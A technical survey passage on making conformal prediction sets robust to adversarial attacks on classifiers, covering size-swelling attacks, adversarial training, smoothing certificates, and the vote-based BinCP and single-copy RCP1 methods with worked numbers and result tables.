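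The claim that VRCP covers more norms also needs qualifying. Gaussian smoothing protects against ℓ1 changes of the same radius, since the Euclidean length of a change never exceeds its ℓ1 length. An ℓ∞ change of at most 0.001 to a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of at most 0.055, well within the radii that smoothing handles. On a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photograph, the length can reach 0.39. A direct ℓ∞ bound would therefore help most on large images, to which verifiers do not yet scale. Lip-rcp, as tested, gives bounds only for Euclidean distance.

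## Attacks that remove the true label or swell the set, 2024–2026

Smoothing, verifiers and Lipschitz networks are all used to keep the true label in the prediction set. An attacker may instead try to fill the set with wrong labels, which can make it as useless as a set that lacks the true label.

### Two aims for an attacker

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), a paper on how properties such as robustness and uncertainty estimation affect each other, distinguishes two kinds of attack. The first removes the true label from the prediction set, as in the drop from 90% coverage to about 30% on CIFAR-10, and the second leaves it in but adds wrong labels. Some systems hand an input to a person whenever the set does not contain exactly one label. An attacker who enlarges the sets can overwhelm the reviewers or force the system to defer on any input the attacker chooses.

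Robust coverage limits only attacks that remove the true label. A method that always returns every label has perfect robust coverage, because its set always contains the true one. Protecting the true label also makes the set easier to swell. In the earlier RSCP example, the margin lowers the threshold from 0.20 to 0.09, so an attacker can add a wrong label by raising its smoothed score to only 0.09.

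The published set sizes under attack are weak evidence about this risk, because the attacks aimed to lower the true label's score rather than maximise set size. Zargarbashi and colleagues found slightly larger sets on attacked images than on clean ones, and Gendler and colleagues found almost no difference.

### A size-maximising attack

Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, designed an attack on set size called OPSA, for "optimal size attack". Like conformal training, OPSA uses a smooth stand-in for set size:

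M_T(x, τ) = Σ_k sigmoid((f_k(x) − τ)/T),

where f_k(x) is the logit of label k, τ the acceptance threshold and T a positive constant. As T approaches zero, each term approaches 1 for labels above the threshold and 0 for labels below it, so the sum approaches the set size.

The attacker usually does not know τ, which depends on the defender's calibration data and coverage target, so OPSA replaces it with the true label's own logit on the altered image. The true label then always contributes ½, and the rest of the sum is a soft count of the labels that outrank it. Suppose the true label has a logit of 3 and three other labels have 2, 0 and −1. With T = 1, the sum is 0.83. If an attack lowers the true label's logit to 1.5 and changes the others to 1.8, 1.2 and 0.5, the sum rises to 1.77. OPSA starts at a random point in the ball and increases the sum step by step, as PGD does with the network's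 loss.

OPSA therefore pushes the true label down the ranking, much as an attack on coverage does, and would often remove it from sets built with a threshold from clean images. Bao and colleagues attacked the calibration images as well as the test images, which also lowered the threshold, so coverage stayed near 90% but the sets grew. Their results show how large the sets must be to keep their coverage under a known attack, but not how many labels an attacker can add when the threshold is fixed.

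The next table gives average set sizes on CIFAR-10, where the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or eight brightness levels. Each column is a ResNet-34 network with a different form of adversarial training (training on attacked images). TRADES also penalises differences between the predictions on clean and attacked images, and MART gives more weight to examples that the network gets wrong. The BETA attack maximises the lead of a wrong label over the true one. AutoAttack is a standard collection of attacks for measuring accuracy.

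| Attack | FGSM training | PGD training | TRADES | MART | BETA training | OPSA training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 4.15 | 1.51 | 1.29 | 7.06 | 1.24 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 7.07 | 4.47 | 3.97 | 5.19 | 6.84 | 3.24 |
| AutoAttack | 5.77 | 4.16 | 2.66 | 3.95 | 7.71 | 2.36 |
| OPSA, 10 steps | 7.29 | 4.50 | 4.02 | 5.40 | 7.34 | 3.11 |

OPSA produced the largest sets on the first four networks, but its lead over PGD was at most 0.22 labels. On CIFAR-100, its lead on the same networks was at most about one of the 100 labels. The small gap makes sense because PGD also lowers the true label's score. AutoAttack gave smaller sets than PGD on every network except the BETA-trained one, so an attack that sharply reduces accuracy does not necessarily enlarge the sets as much.

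OPSA training is a defence that applies a form of conformal training to images altered by the OPSA attack. On CIFAR-10 it gave the smallest sets under every attack that Bao and colleagues tried. On CIFAR-100 it did not always give the smallest sets. Under 10-step PGD its sets averaged 34 labels, compared with 32 for TRADES. The method places no limit on how large the sets could become under a different attack.

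### Adversarial training and set size

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) examined how adversarial training affects prediction sets in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*. They first attacked normally trained networks with PGD at 8/255. APS kept its coverage, but its sets contained nearly every label on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, compared with averages of 1.03 and 2.39 labels, respectively, on clean images. The threshold was presumably calibrated on attacked images too, since one calibrated on clean images was unlikely to keep the coverage.

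They then compared plain adversarial training with TRADES and MART on the CIFAR datasets, Caltech256 (everyday objects) and CUB200 (bird species). The table shows the results under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | CUB200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack, plain | 47.8% | 24.9% | 43.4% | 23.3% |
| Accuracy under attack, TRADES | 50.5% | 26.3% | 43.7% | 22.3% |
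| Accuracy under attack, MART | 48.7% | 27.4% | 44.6% | 24.0% |
| Set size, plain | 2.54 | 14.3 | 23.7 | 17.8 |
| Set size, TRADES | 2.49 | 12.2 | 22.8 | 22.3 |
| Set size, MART | 3.07 | 15.3 | 28.9 | 25.0 |

MART raised accuracy and enlarged the sets on all four datasets. Liu and colleagues say that MART and TRADES both often enlarge the sets, but in their results TRADES gave smaller sets on the three datasets where it raised accuracy and larger ones only on CUB200, where accuracy fell. In the CIFAR-100 tests of Bao and colleagues, both methods gave smaller sets than plain PGD training. Higher accuracy under attack therefore neither guarantees smaller sets nor generally enlarges them.

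Accuracy and set size can diverge because accuracy depends only on whether the true label ranks first, while set size also depends on how low that label ranks when the network is wrong and how evenly the network spreads its probability. Liu and colleagues measured this spread by the entropy of the softmax output, which is highest when all labels are equally likely. MART and TRADES both raised entropy, but TRADES still mostly had smaller sets, so entropy cannot be the whole explanation.

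Liu and colleagues' remedy adds 0.3 times the entropy to the training loss and weights each example by the rank of its true label. The weights follow a Beta distribution and favour examples whose true label the network already ranks fairly high. They prove that the weighted loss is an upper bound on expected set size, and both changes made the sets smaller in their experiments. Like OPSA training, the method improves results but gives no certified guarantee.

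### How far an attack can swell a smoothed set

Smoothing does imply a limit on swelling, because the bound on score changes applies to wrong labels as well as the true one. With exact averages, the transformed score s̃ of any label changes by at most r/σ between the clean image x and an attacked image x̃ within distance r. The RSCP set for the attacked image contains y if

s̃(x̃, y) ≥ q̃ − r/σ.

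The clean score of the same label must then satisfy

s̃(x, y) ≥ s̃(x̃, y) − r/σ ≥ q̃ − 2r/σ.

This is the acceptance rule for the clean image at twice the radius, so every label in the attacked set also belongs to that larger clean set. In the other direction, a label with a clean score of at least q̃ stays above the lowered threshold under attack. Together,

C₀(x) ⊆ C_r(x̃) ⊆ C₂ᵣ(x),

where C₀(x) is the smoothed set with the original threshold.

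In the earlier example, with a threshold of 0.20 and r/σ = 0.5, the cut-off is 0.09 for radius r and about 0.03 for 2r. The robust set for the clean image has three labels, and the upper limit for an attacked image is all five. This limit may be loose because it treats each label separately, and a single change to the image may not raise the scores of both remaining labels enough to include them.

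A defender can measure this limit on set size without running any attack. The average size of C_r under any attack within radius r is at most the average size of C₂ᵣ(x) on the same test images when clean. CAS allows a similar check, because with calibration-time certification a label can enter the attacked set only if its upper bound on the clean image reaches q_low. For lip-rcp, only labels with a clean logit of at least t − 2r can enter the attacked set, and this limit has no sampling error.

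The smoothed softmax scores of all labels sum to one, so at most 11 labels can reach a score of 0.09, regardless of the number of classes or the attack. APS scores and the transformed scores of Yan and colleagues do not sum to one, so this limit does not apply to them.

Sampling weakens both limits. Coverage depends only on the estimate for the true label, but a limit on swelling has to hold for every label at once. With 1,000 labels, 256 noisy copies and a total failure probability of 0.001, this requirement raises the Hoeffding margin from 0.116 to 0.164. If the margins are already so wide that the robust set contains every label, an attacker cannot enlarge it.

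*Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (2026) proves a similar result for a system in which several computers, some of which may be corrupt, hold separate document collections and report scores for candidate answers. It shows that every answer in the attacked set has an honest score within a fixed distance of the threshold. This distance grows with the range of possible reports and the number of computers that may be corrupt. The set swells most when corrupt computers report poor fits during calibration, which loosens the threshold, and good fits for the new question.

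### Calibrating on attacked data

Some defences protect against particular attacks without providing a worst-case certificate. If the defender applies the same attack to the calibration images as the attacker applies to the test image, the attacked examples are exchangeable and the ordinary coverage proof applies. The threshold drops to match the attacked scores, so the prediction sets grow.

The difficulty is that the defender must guess the attack. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, studied what happens if the guess has the wrong strength. In their approximation for small attacks, coverage rises with the strength used in calibration and falls with the strength used at test time. For a chosen tolerance β, coverage stays between 1 − α − β and 1 − α + β over an interval of test strengths. Stronger calibration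 attacks move this interval upwards without changing its length, which is proportional to

β / (‖∇f‖ · g),

where ‖∇f‖ is the sensitivity of the true label's probability to the input and g is the density of true-label scores at the threshold. The interval is short if the network is sensitive or many scores lie near the threshold.

Qian and Xing calibrated vision transformers and ResNets at attack strengths of 8/255 and 16/255 per pixel value, and tested them up to six levels above and below those strengths. As predicted, stronger calibration attacks gave higher coverage. The approximation predicts no change in the range of test strengths that keeps coverage between 88% and 92%, but that range was wider at 16/255 than at 8/255. Adversarially trained networks gave much smaller prediction sets than ordinary ones.

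All these experiments used FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, in both calibration and testing. A defender who calibrates with FGSM at 8/255 has no guarantee against PGD at 8/255, which can lower scores further within the same limit. The theory also uses Euclidean distance, while the experiments limit the change to each pixel. The result is a guide to how coverage varies with the strength of a known attack, but the exact guarantee holds only when the calibration and test attacks match.

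### Preparing for a list of attacks

In *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging*, Luo, Bao and colleagues (2024) calibrate a given network separately under four attacks (FGSM, PGD, SPSA and Carlini–Wagner) and on unchanged images, then keep the lowest of the five thresholds. This gives coverage of at least 1 − α under any one of the five conditions.

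They then choose the network by treating the problem as a zero-sum game. The defender picks one of several networks, most of them adversarially trained against a particular attack, and the attacker picks an attack. The attacker's payoff is the average set size. A solver finds the equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its choice. In general the defender may have to randomize among networks, but in these experiments the best strategy was often to use a single network.

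How much the prediction sets grow when the threshold covers every attack depends heavily on the network. On OrganAMNIST, a dataset of abdominal CT scans with 11 classes, APS with an ordinary network returned 1.27 labels per clean image when calibrated on clean images and 5.01 with the threshold for the full list of attacks. With a PGD-trained network, it returned 1.24 labels with either threshold. Under a PGD attack, the PGD-trained network's sets grew from 1.43 labels with a threshold matched to that attack to 1.57 with the full-list threshold.

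The coverage guarantee assumes that the attacker uses the same listed attack on every image. An attacker who tries all five options on each image and keeps the most harmful one could raise the miss rate from 10% to 50% if the options cause misses on different images. Calibrating on each calibration image's lowest score across the five options would close this gap, but the guarantee would still not cover unlisted attacks.

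One result also conflicts with the theorem. On PathMNIST, a set of colon tissue images, smoothed scores from an ordinary network had 56% coverage under PGD, even though PGD was on the list. If the calibration and test attacks had matched, coverage would have stayed near 90% or above, so the experiment must have violated at least one of the theorem's assumptions.

### Intrusion detection and features the attacker cannot reach

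*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) applies conformal prediction to language models that classify network traffic. An attacker can alter some features of their own traffic, such as the number of packets and the duration of a connection. The system passes a case to a human analyst whenever the prediction set does not contain exactly one label, so attacks that swell the set can create more work for analysts.

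The first defence calibrates on traffic with random changes to the features the attacker controls. The coverage guarantee holds if the test traffic has random changes from the same distribution. On the CIC-IDS-2018 dataset, such changes reduced coverage to 39%, against a target of 95%, and the new calibration restored it to 95%. But the sets then averaged 4.2 of the five labels, so analysts would have to examine nearly every case. The model ranked the true label among its top two only 59% of the time, and changing the threshold cannot improve the ranking. On HIKARI-2021, where the true label was always among the top two, the method restored coverage with sets of close to one label.

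Li then tested an attacker who queries the model's scores for 20 random changes and keeps the change that gives the true label the lowest probability. On CIC-IDS-2018, this reduced coverage to about 88% for LLaMA3-8B and 76–79% for Qwen3-8B. A second theorem guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α − δ, where δ is the total variation distance between the calibration and test score distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. The defender cannot know δ in advance for an unknown attacker, and observed coverage shows only that δ was at least as large as the shortfall from 1 − α.

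The other defence removes every feature that the attacker can affect, directly or indirectly. If the attacker controls the packet count, for example, the defence must also remove the packet rate, which is the count divided by the duration. The attack then leaves the model's input unchanged, so the prediction set is unchanged too. Coverage therefore stays the same as on clean data, and the set cannot swell, even if the attacker knows the model, the threshold and the true label.

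On a third dataset, RT-IoT2022, Li found the indirect features by making eight random changes to each sampled record and discarding every feature that changed as a result. None of 180 later attack attempts changed the remaining input. With all features, the same attacks reduced coverage to less than 1%. When only the features under direct control were removed, coverage still fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The full defence lowered clean accuracy by 7 to 14 points and increased the size of clean sets from about 0.95 labels to between 1.10 and 1.44. The exact guarantee holds only if the random changes reveal every indirect feature, which a finite number of trials cannot prove.

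This approach suits traffic records because they contain fields the attacker cannot change. It does not apply to images perturbed within a Euclidean ball, where the attacker may change any pixel.

### Attack budgets and certified radii

Research on attacks uses much larger budgets than research on certificates. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is about 14 times the radius of 0.125 in the original RSCP experiments. Liu and colleagues note that even 0.5, the common Euclidean budget for attacks on CIFAR-10, is four times that radius.

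The gap is wider for large images. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a radius of 0.25 spread evenly over them changes each value by only 0.16 of a brightness level. An attacker who concentrates the whole change on one value can shift it by at most a quarter of its range.

The last column of the table shows the noise that would keep r/σ at 0.5, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

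| Change | Euclidean length | Noise level σ for r/σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| RSCP radius on CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| RSCP radius on ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Common Euclidean attack budget on CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 8/255 on every value, CIFAR-10 | 1.74 | 3.5 |
| 8/255 on every value, 224 × 224 image | 12.2 | 24 |
| 50 × 50 patch changed by half the range | 43 | 87 |

Noise with σ = 3.5 is several times the range from black to white, so a network could recover almost nothing from the image. Keeping σ at 0.25 would instead give r/σ of about 7 for a radius of 1.74, which would lower a threshold of 0.20 to almost exactly zero. Gaussian smoothing with the Euclidean bound therefore cannot give useful sets at 8/255.

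Failures at this budget are consistent with the smoothing theorems. In preliminary trials on CIFAR-100, Qian and Xing found that RSCP lost its coverage under an 8/255 attack. Liu and colleagues found that at a Euclidean budget of 0.5, RSCP with an ordinary network returned nearly every label. But a certificate at 0.125 gives no guarantee against the attacks in most robustness benchmarks.

### Patches

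A patch attack changes a small region of the image as much as the attacker likes, for example with a printed sticker in front of the camera. A 50 × 50 pixel colour patch contains 7,500 values. Changing each by half its range gives a Euclidean length of √7,500 × 0.5, or about 43, which is more than 170 times a radius of 0.25. A Euclidean certificate suits this attack poorly because it must also protect against changes of the same length spread over the whole image.

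None of the conformal methods from RSCP to lip-rcp has a guarantee designed for patches. A verifier like the one Jeary and colleagues use could in principle bound the scores over all possible values inside a patch. But it would have to do this for each of the 30,625 positions that a 50 × 50 patch can take in a 224 × 224 image, and the bounds would probably be very loose because each value in the patch could be anything from 0 to 1.

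The conformal part of the proof would need little change, because it requires only a known limit on how far an attack can move the score. As an invented example, suppose the defender classifies 224 vertical strips of the image separately, each 20 pixels wide, with one strip starting at every column and wrapping around the edge. A label's overall score is the average of its scores on the strips, which lie between 0 and 1. A patch 50 pixels wide touches at most 69 strips, or 31% of them, so it can move the overall score by at most 0.31. Lowering the threshold by 0.31 would then guarantee robust coverage wherever the patch is. The sets would be informative only if the original threshold were above 0.31, which requires a network that can recognise most images from narrow strips. The average is exact, so it needs no sampling correction, but each image takes 224 forward passes.

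## Counting votes cuts thousands of samples to about 150, 2025

By 2024, smoothing already gave useful guarantees against attacks within a Euclidean ball, but it required many forward passes. The original CAS experiments ran the network on 10,000 noisy copies of each image. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski reduced this to about 150 on CIFAR-10 with binarized conformal prediction (BinCP), which counts how many noisy copies give a label a high enough score instead of averaging the scores.

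### From scores to votes

BinCP uses two numbers, a score threshold τ and a required share p. A noisy copy counts as a yes vote for label y if the score of y on that copy is at least τ. The prediction set contains every label with a large enough share of yes votes:

C(x) = {y : Pr[s(x + ε, y) ≥ τ] ≥ p}.

The defender chooses p, and calibration determines τ. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski set p = 0.6 in their image experiments. For each calibration image, they find the highest threshold that a share p of the true label's noisy scores reach. If five noisy copies give the true label scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, this threshold is 0.4, because three of the five scores reach it. The n calibration images give n thresholds, and τ is the k-th smallest, with k as in vanilla conformal prediction.

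The vote rule is ordinary conformal prediction with a new score, t(x, y), defined as the highest threshold that a share p of the noisy scores of y reach. This score is higher for labels that fit better, and label y gets enough votes at τ exactly when t(x, y) ≥ τ, which is the usual acceptance rule. The rank argument therefore gives coverage of at least 1 − α on clean data. The guarantee holds even if the defender computes t from a few noisy copies, since conformal prediction allows random scores.

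The defender can also fix τ, compute each calibration image's share of yes votes, and take the k-th smallest share as p. The two methods agree if the noisy scores have a continuous distribution without gaps. For example, calibrating τ for p = 0.6 and then calibrating p for that τ gives 0.6 again. Neither method needs a bounded score, so BinCP also works with raw logits, although softmax scores gave smaller sets.

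Yan and colleagues applied a steep sigmoid that pushed nearly every score towards 0 or 1, which was already close to a vote. BinCP replaces the sigmoid with an exact step function and needs no separate held-out images to choose the threshold.

### One certificate for every input

As with the shares in CAS, the half-space bound limits how far an attack can move the share of yes votes. If the share on the clean image is v, the share on an attacked image lies between

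lower(v) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) − r/σ) and upper(v) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) + r/σ).

The robust version of BinCP keeps τ and reduces the required share from p to lower(p). With probability at least 1 − α, the true label's share v on the clean image is at least p. An attack can reduce this share no further than lower(v), which is at least lower(p) because the function is increasing, so the true label stays in the set.

For p = 0.6, r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(0.6) is 0.253. Subtracting r/σ = 0.5 gives −0.247, and Φ(−0.247) is about 0.40. A label therefore needs yes votes from about 40% of the noisy copies instead of 60%. The calculation does not depend on the image, so the defender does it only once.

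Certifying each image separately would give the same sets. At test time, the defender would accept a label if upper(v) ≥ p, where v is now its share on the received image. Applying the lower bound to both sides gives

lower(upper(v)) ≥ lower(p).

The left side equals v because one function adds r/σ on the transformed scale and the other subtracts it, so the condition is again v ≥ lower(p). Certifying the calibration shares instead gives the same lower(p), because the bound does not change their order, as with RSCP.

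RSCP also used a single margin for all images, whereas CAS needs a separate bound for each calibration image. BinCP's main advantage over RSCP is that its certificate lowers a share the defender chose, rather than the score threshold, which RSCP often lowers to below the sampling margin. A share of 0.40 leaves much more room for sampling error.

The single-certificate proof also works for binary data if the limits on added and deleted 1s are swapped in the upper bound. The choice of p matters more for binary data. On the Cora-ML citation network, adding one word can cut a share of 0.9 to 0.55, and would cut a share of 0.6 to 0.36. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski used p = 0.9 for that dataset. They report that small changes in p made no difference on images.

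### A smaller sampling correction

The defender still has to estimate the shares from N noisy copies. For averages of arbitrary scores, this requires a general inequality such as Hoeffding's. But the number of yes votes among N independent copies follows a binomial distribution, so the defender can compute the error directly with a Clopper–Pearson interval. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) defines the lower bound for s yes votes as the largest true share at which s or more yes votes would have a probability of at most δ. The upper bound is the smallest true share at which s or fewer would have a probability of at most δ.

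Like CAS, BinCP calibrates at 1 − α + η to allow for a total failure probability η. It divides η equally among the n calibration images and the K labels of the test image, so each interval gets δ = η/(n + K). With 200 calibration images, ten classes and η = 0.002, there are 210 intervals and δ is about 0.0000095.

The next table works through the example with these values, p = 0.6 and r/σ = 0.5.

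| | 150 copies | 2,000 copies | Exact shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on a share observed as 0.6 | 0.423 | 0.552 | 0.600 |
| Required share after the certificate | 0.244 | 0.356 | 0.403 |
| Smallest observed share that admits a label | 0.107 | 0.31 | 0.403 |

With 150 copies, 90 yes votes guarantee a true share of only 0.423, which the certificate reduces to 0.244. A label enters the set if the upper bound on its own share reaches 0.244, which takes 16 yes votes. The correction is still large, but a label with no yes votes has an upper bound of 0.074 and stays out. With 30 copies, the required share drops to 0.10 and the upper bound for a label with no yes votes rises to 0.32, so every label enters.

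The Clopper–Pearson interval improves on Hoeffding's inequality mostly when the observed share is near 0 or 1. At 150 copies and the same δ, Hoeffding's margin is 0.196 for every share, while the Clopper–Pearson margin is 0.177 for a share of 0.6 and 0.074 for a share of 0. Implausible labels usually have shares near 0, so the tighter interval helps exclude them. In a simulation with normally distributed scores and thresholds well above the mean, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that Clopper–Pearson with 100 samples had a smaller error than the Bernstein inequality with 250.

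As in CAS, dividing the budget this way is stricter than coverage requires. If the defender fixes p in advance, the two-margin proof of RSCP+ also works for votes, with δ = 0.001 for each interval. With 150 copies, a label would then need about 17% of the votes instead of 11%.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski suggest that prediction sets grow on datasets with many classes because the budget must cover more labels. This effect is modest for BinCP. Going from ten classes to 1,000 raises the number of intervals in the example from 210 to 1,200, which lowers the bound at 150 copies from 0.423 to 0.408. The number of implausible labels scoring just below the cut-off is probably a bigger problem. A cut-off that is slightly too low can add at most nine wrong labels on CIFAR-10, but hundreds on ImageNet.

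### Set sizes on CIFAR-10

The experiments use the noise-trained ResNet-110 of Cohen and colleagues, about 200 calibration images, and a target coverage of 90%. In the table below, the rows for 50 to 200 copies come from the follow-up by Zargarbashi and colleagues on single-copy prediction, and the last two rows come from the original paper.

| Method and noisy copies | σ = 0.25, r = 0.12 | σ = 0.25, r = 0.25 | σ = 0.5, r = 0.25 | σ = 0.5, r = 0.5 |
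|---|---|---|---|---|
| BinCP, 50 | 3.6 | 10 | 5.5 | 10 |
| BinCP, 70 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| BinCP, 100 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| BinCP, 150 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| BinCP, 200 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| BinCP, 2,000 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| CAS, 2,000 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

BinCP with 200 copies comes close to CAS with 2,000. At 150 copies, the sets are usable but still about 30% larger than at 2,000. The number of copies needed also rises with r/σ. At σ = 0.25, for example, 50 copies give informative sets for r = 0.12 but trivial ones for r = 0.25.

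With 2,000 copies each, the lead over CAS depends on the radius and the coverage target.

| Noise level σ | Radius r | CAS, 90% | BinCP, 90% | CAS, 95% | BinCP, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 2.18 | 1.95 | 4.08 | 2.83 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.79 | 2.39 | 6.75 | 3.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 7.82 | 3.48 | 9.95 | 4.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.27 | 2.84 | 4.85 | 3.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 4.22 | 3.52 | 6.44 | 4.51 |
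| 0.5 | 0.75 | 5.71 | 4.29 | 9.29 | 5.32 |

At a 90% coverage target and small radii, BinCP's prediction sets are smaller than CAS's by less than one label on average. The gap widens at large radii and at the 95% target, where CAS has too few samples. The pattern was similar with APS scores.

BinCP also tolerates a mismatch between training and test noise better than CAS. With a network trained at σ = 0.12 and smoothed at σ = 0.25, CAS returned all ten labels even at r = 0.06, while BinCP returned 4.9. BinCP returned only 1.8 labels when the noise matched, so it still needs suitable training.

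Zargarbashi and Bojchevski also compared BinCP with RSCP+ and its score transformation. They objected that Yan and colleagues calibrated and tuned on 5,250 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, more labelled data than many users have. BinCP gave smaller sets in their own comparison, which used about 380 labelled images (200 of them for the transformation) and 2,000 noisy copies. Using the transformed score inside BinCP made the sets slightly smaller still at larger radii.

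### CAS and BinCP on ImageNet

On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and σ = 0.5, corrected CAS returned trivial sets at a 90% coverage target, even with 2,000 copies. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski therefore compared the methods at 85%, where CAS gave informative sets. BinCP's sets were smaller, and the gap narrowed as the number of copies grew.

Without the sampling correction, BinCP and CAS gave sets of similar size. The correction enlarged BinCP's sets only slightly but made those of CAS much larger, so BinCP's advantage on ImageNet comes almost entirely from its smaller correction. With unlimited copies, counting votes would give sets only slightly smaller than using the whole distribution of scores.

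The follow-up paper's single-copy method produced sets averaging 34 labels at a 90% target and r = 0.25. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the method's sets as similar in size to those of BinCP with 64 to 128 copies.

### Exact votes for ℓ1 attacks

For attacks measured in ℓ1 distance, the sum of the sizes of all changes, BinCP can avoid sampling error altogether. It uses a smoothing scheme that Levine and Feizi developed in 2021, based on uniform noise of width 2λ. Under this scheme, the share of yes votes changes by at most 1/(2λ) per unit of ℓ1 distance, so the bounds are

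lower(v) = v − r/(2λ) and upper(v) = v + r/(2λ).

These functions are also inverses of each other, so one certificate is again enough. With λ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, a required share of 0.6 falls to 0.35. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, about 0.29, would lower the same share to 0.27.

The guarantee requires the noise on each pixel value to be uniform, but not independent of the noise on the others, so a single random shift can determine all the noise. Since the pixel values of a digital image lie on a grid with steps of 1/255, there are only 255 distinct shifts when λ = 0.5. The defender can run the network on all of them and count the votes exactly. This removes the sampling correction and the risk of an unlucky draw, but it still takes hundreds of forward passes.

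On CIFAR-10, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski got much smaller sets with this method than with Gaussian noise at every radius they tested, but the protection is narrower. An ℓ1 budget of 0.25 allows an attacker to change about 64 pixel values by one brightness level, while a Euclidean budget of 0.25, which the Gaussian version also covers, allows the same change to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

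### The remaining cost

BinCP computes one certificate where CAS computes hundreds, but the forward passes take most of the time. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski acknowledge that 150 passes per input is still computationally intensive. Massena and colleagues point out that smoothing also needs N times as much memory at inference. A defender can use less memory by processing the copies in smaller batches, but this takes longer.

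Larger models take longer to process the noisy copies. Zargarbashi and colleagues timed the diffusion model and vision transformer from their single-copy experiments. On an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre graphics card, 128 noisy copies took about 0.14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 4.3 seconds per ImageNet image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) still describes smoothing certificates, which typically need about 2,000 passes per input, as often too computationally demanding for deployment.

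## One noisy copy per input, 2025–2026

BinCP needs about 150 forward passes because it estimates, for each image and label, what share of all possible noisy copies would give a yes vote. RCP1, which Zargarbashi and colleagues introduced in 2025, skips this estimate. It adds noise to every image once, runs ordinary conformal prediction on the noisy images, and bounds how far an attack can lower the procedure's overall coverage.

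### Certifying the coverage probability

The method has three steps.

1. Add one draw of Gaussian noise to each calibration image and compute the score of its true label on that noisy copy.
2. Set the threshold q from these n scores as in vanilla conformal prediction, but for a coverage target 1 − α′ that is higher than the robust coverage 1 − α the user wants.
3. Add one fresh draw of noise to the new image, run the network once, and return every label with a score of at least q.

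Without an attack, the noisy test image is exchangeable with the noisy calibration images, because each image gets independent noise from the same distribution. The rank argument then gives coverage of at least 1 − α′.

To see what an attack can do, hold everything fixed except the noise on the test image: the calibration images and their noise, the threshold, the clean test image x and its true label y. The label enters the set with probability

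v = Pr[s(x + ε, y) ≥ q],

where only ε is random. This is the share of yes votes that BinCP would estimate if its score threshold were q. RCP1 draws a single vote and never learns v, but the half-space bound applies to v all the same. Under any attack within radius r, the probability is still at least

lower(v) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) − r/σ).

The rank argument establishes only that the average of v, over images and calibration draws, is at least 1 − α′. It does not determine how v varies from image to image, so the proof requires the lowest possible average of lower(v) for a given average of v.

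Suppose the average is 0.9 and r/σ is 0.5. If every image has v = 0.9, an attack can reduce coverage to 78.3%. If half the images have v = 0.99 and half have 0.81, the two halves can fall to 96.6% and 64.7%, which average 80.7%. And if the set always contains the true label for 90% of images and never for the rest, an attack cannot change anything and coverage stays at 90%. The even case is the worst because lower(v) is a convex function. Its slope, exp(Φ⁻¹(v) · r/σ − r²/(2σ²)), rises with v. For convex functions, Jensen's inequality gives

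average of lower(v) ≥ lower(average of v) ≥ lower(1 − α′).

The defender then picks α′ so that the right-hand side equals 1 − α. Since adding r/σ undoes subtracting it, the solution is

1 − α′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + r/σ).

The proof needs no sampling correction because the method uses the single noisy score directly, not as an estimate of an average. It also puts no conditions on the score, which need not have known bounds, or on the type of answer, so it covers regression too. Zargarbashi and colleagues prove the convexity for any smoothing noise, not just Gaussian, by writing the bound as the maximum of a family of straight lines.

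### A higher target needs more calibration data

For 90% robust coverage at r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the defender calibrates for about 96.3% coverage, because Φ⁻¹(0.9) + r/σ = 1.28 + 0.5 = 1.78 and Φ(1.78) ≈ 0.963. At r = 0.5, the sum is 2.28 and the target rises to 98.9%. Measured coverage on clean CIFAR-10 images was 96.6% and 99.0% at these two settings.

A target this high requires enough calibration images to make α′(n + 1) at least 1. With fewer, every prediction set contains every label. The next table gives the minimum number of images and the set sizes that Zargarbashi and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 with about 200 calibration images and the same noise-trained ResNet as in the BinCP experiments.

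| Noise σ | Radius r | Calibration target | Fewest calibration images | Set size, RCP1 | Set size, BinCP with 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 96.1% | 25 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 98.9% | 88 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 99.7% | 347 | 10 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 96.3% | 26 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 98.9% | 88 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 99.7% | 369 | 10 | – |

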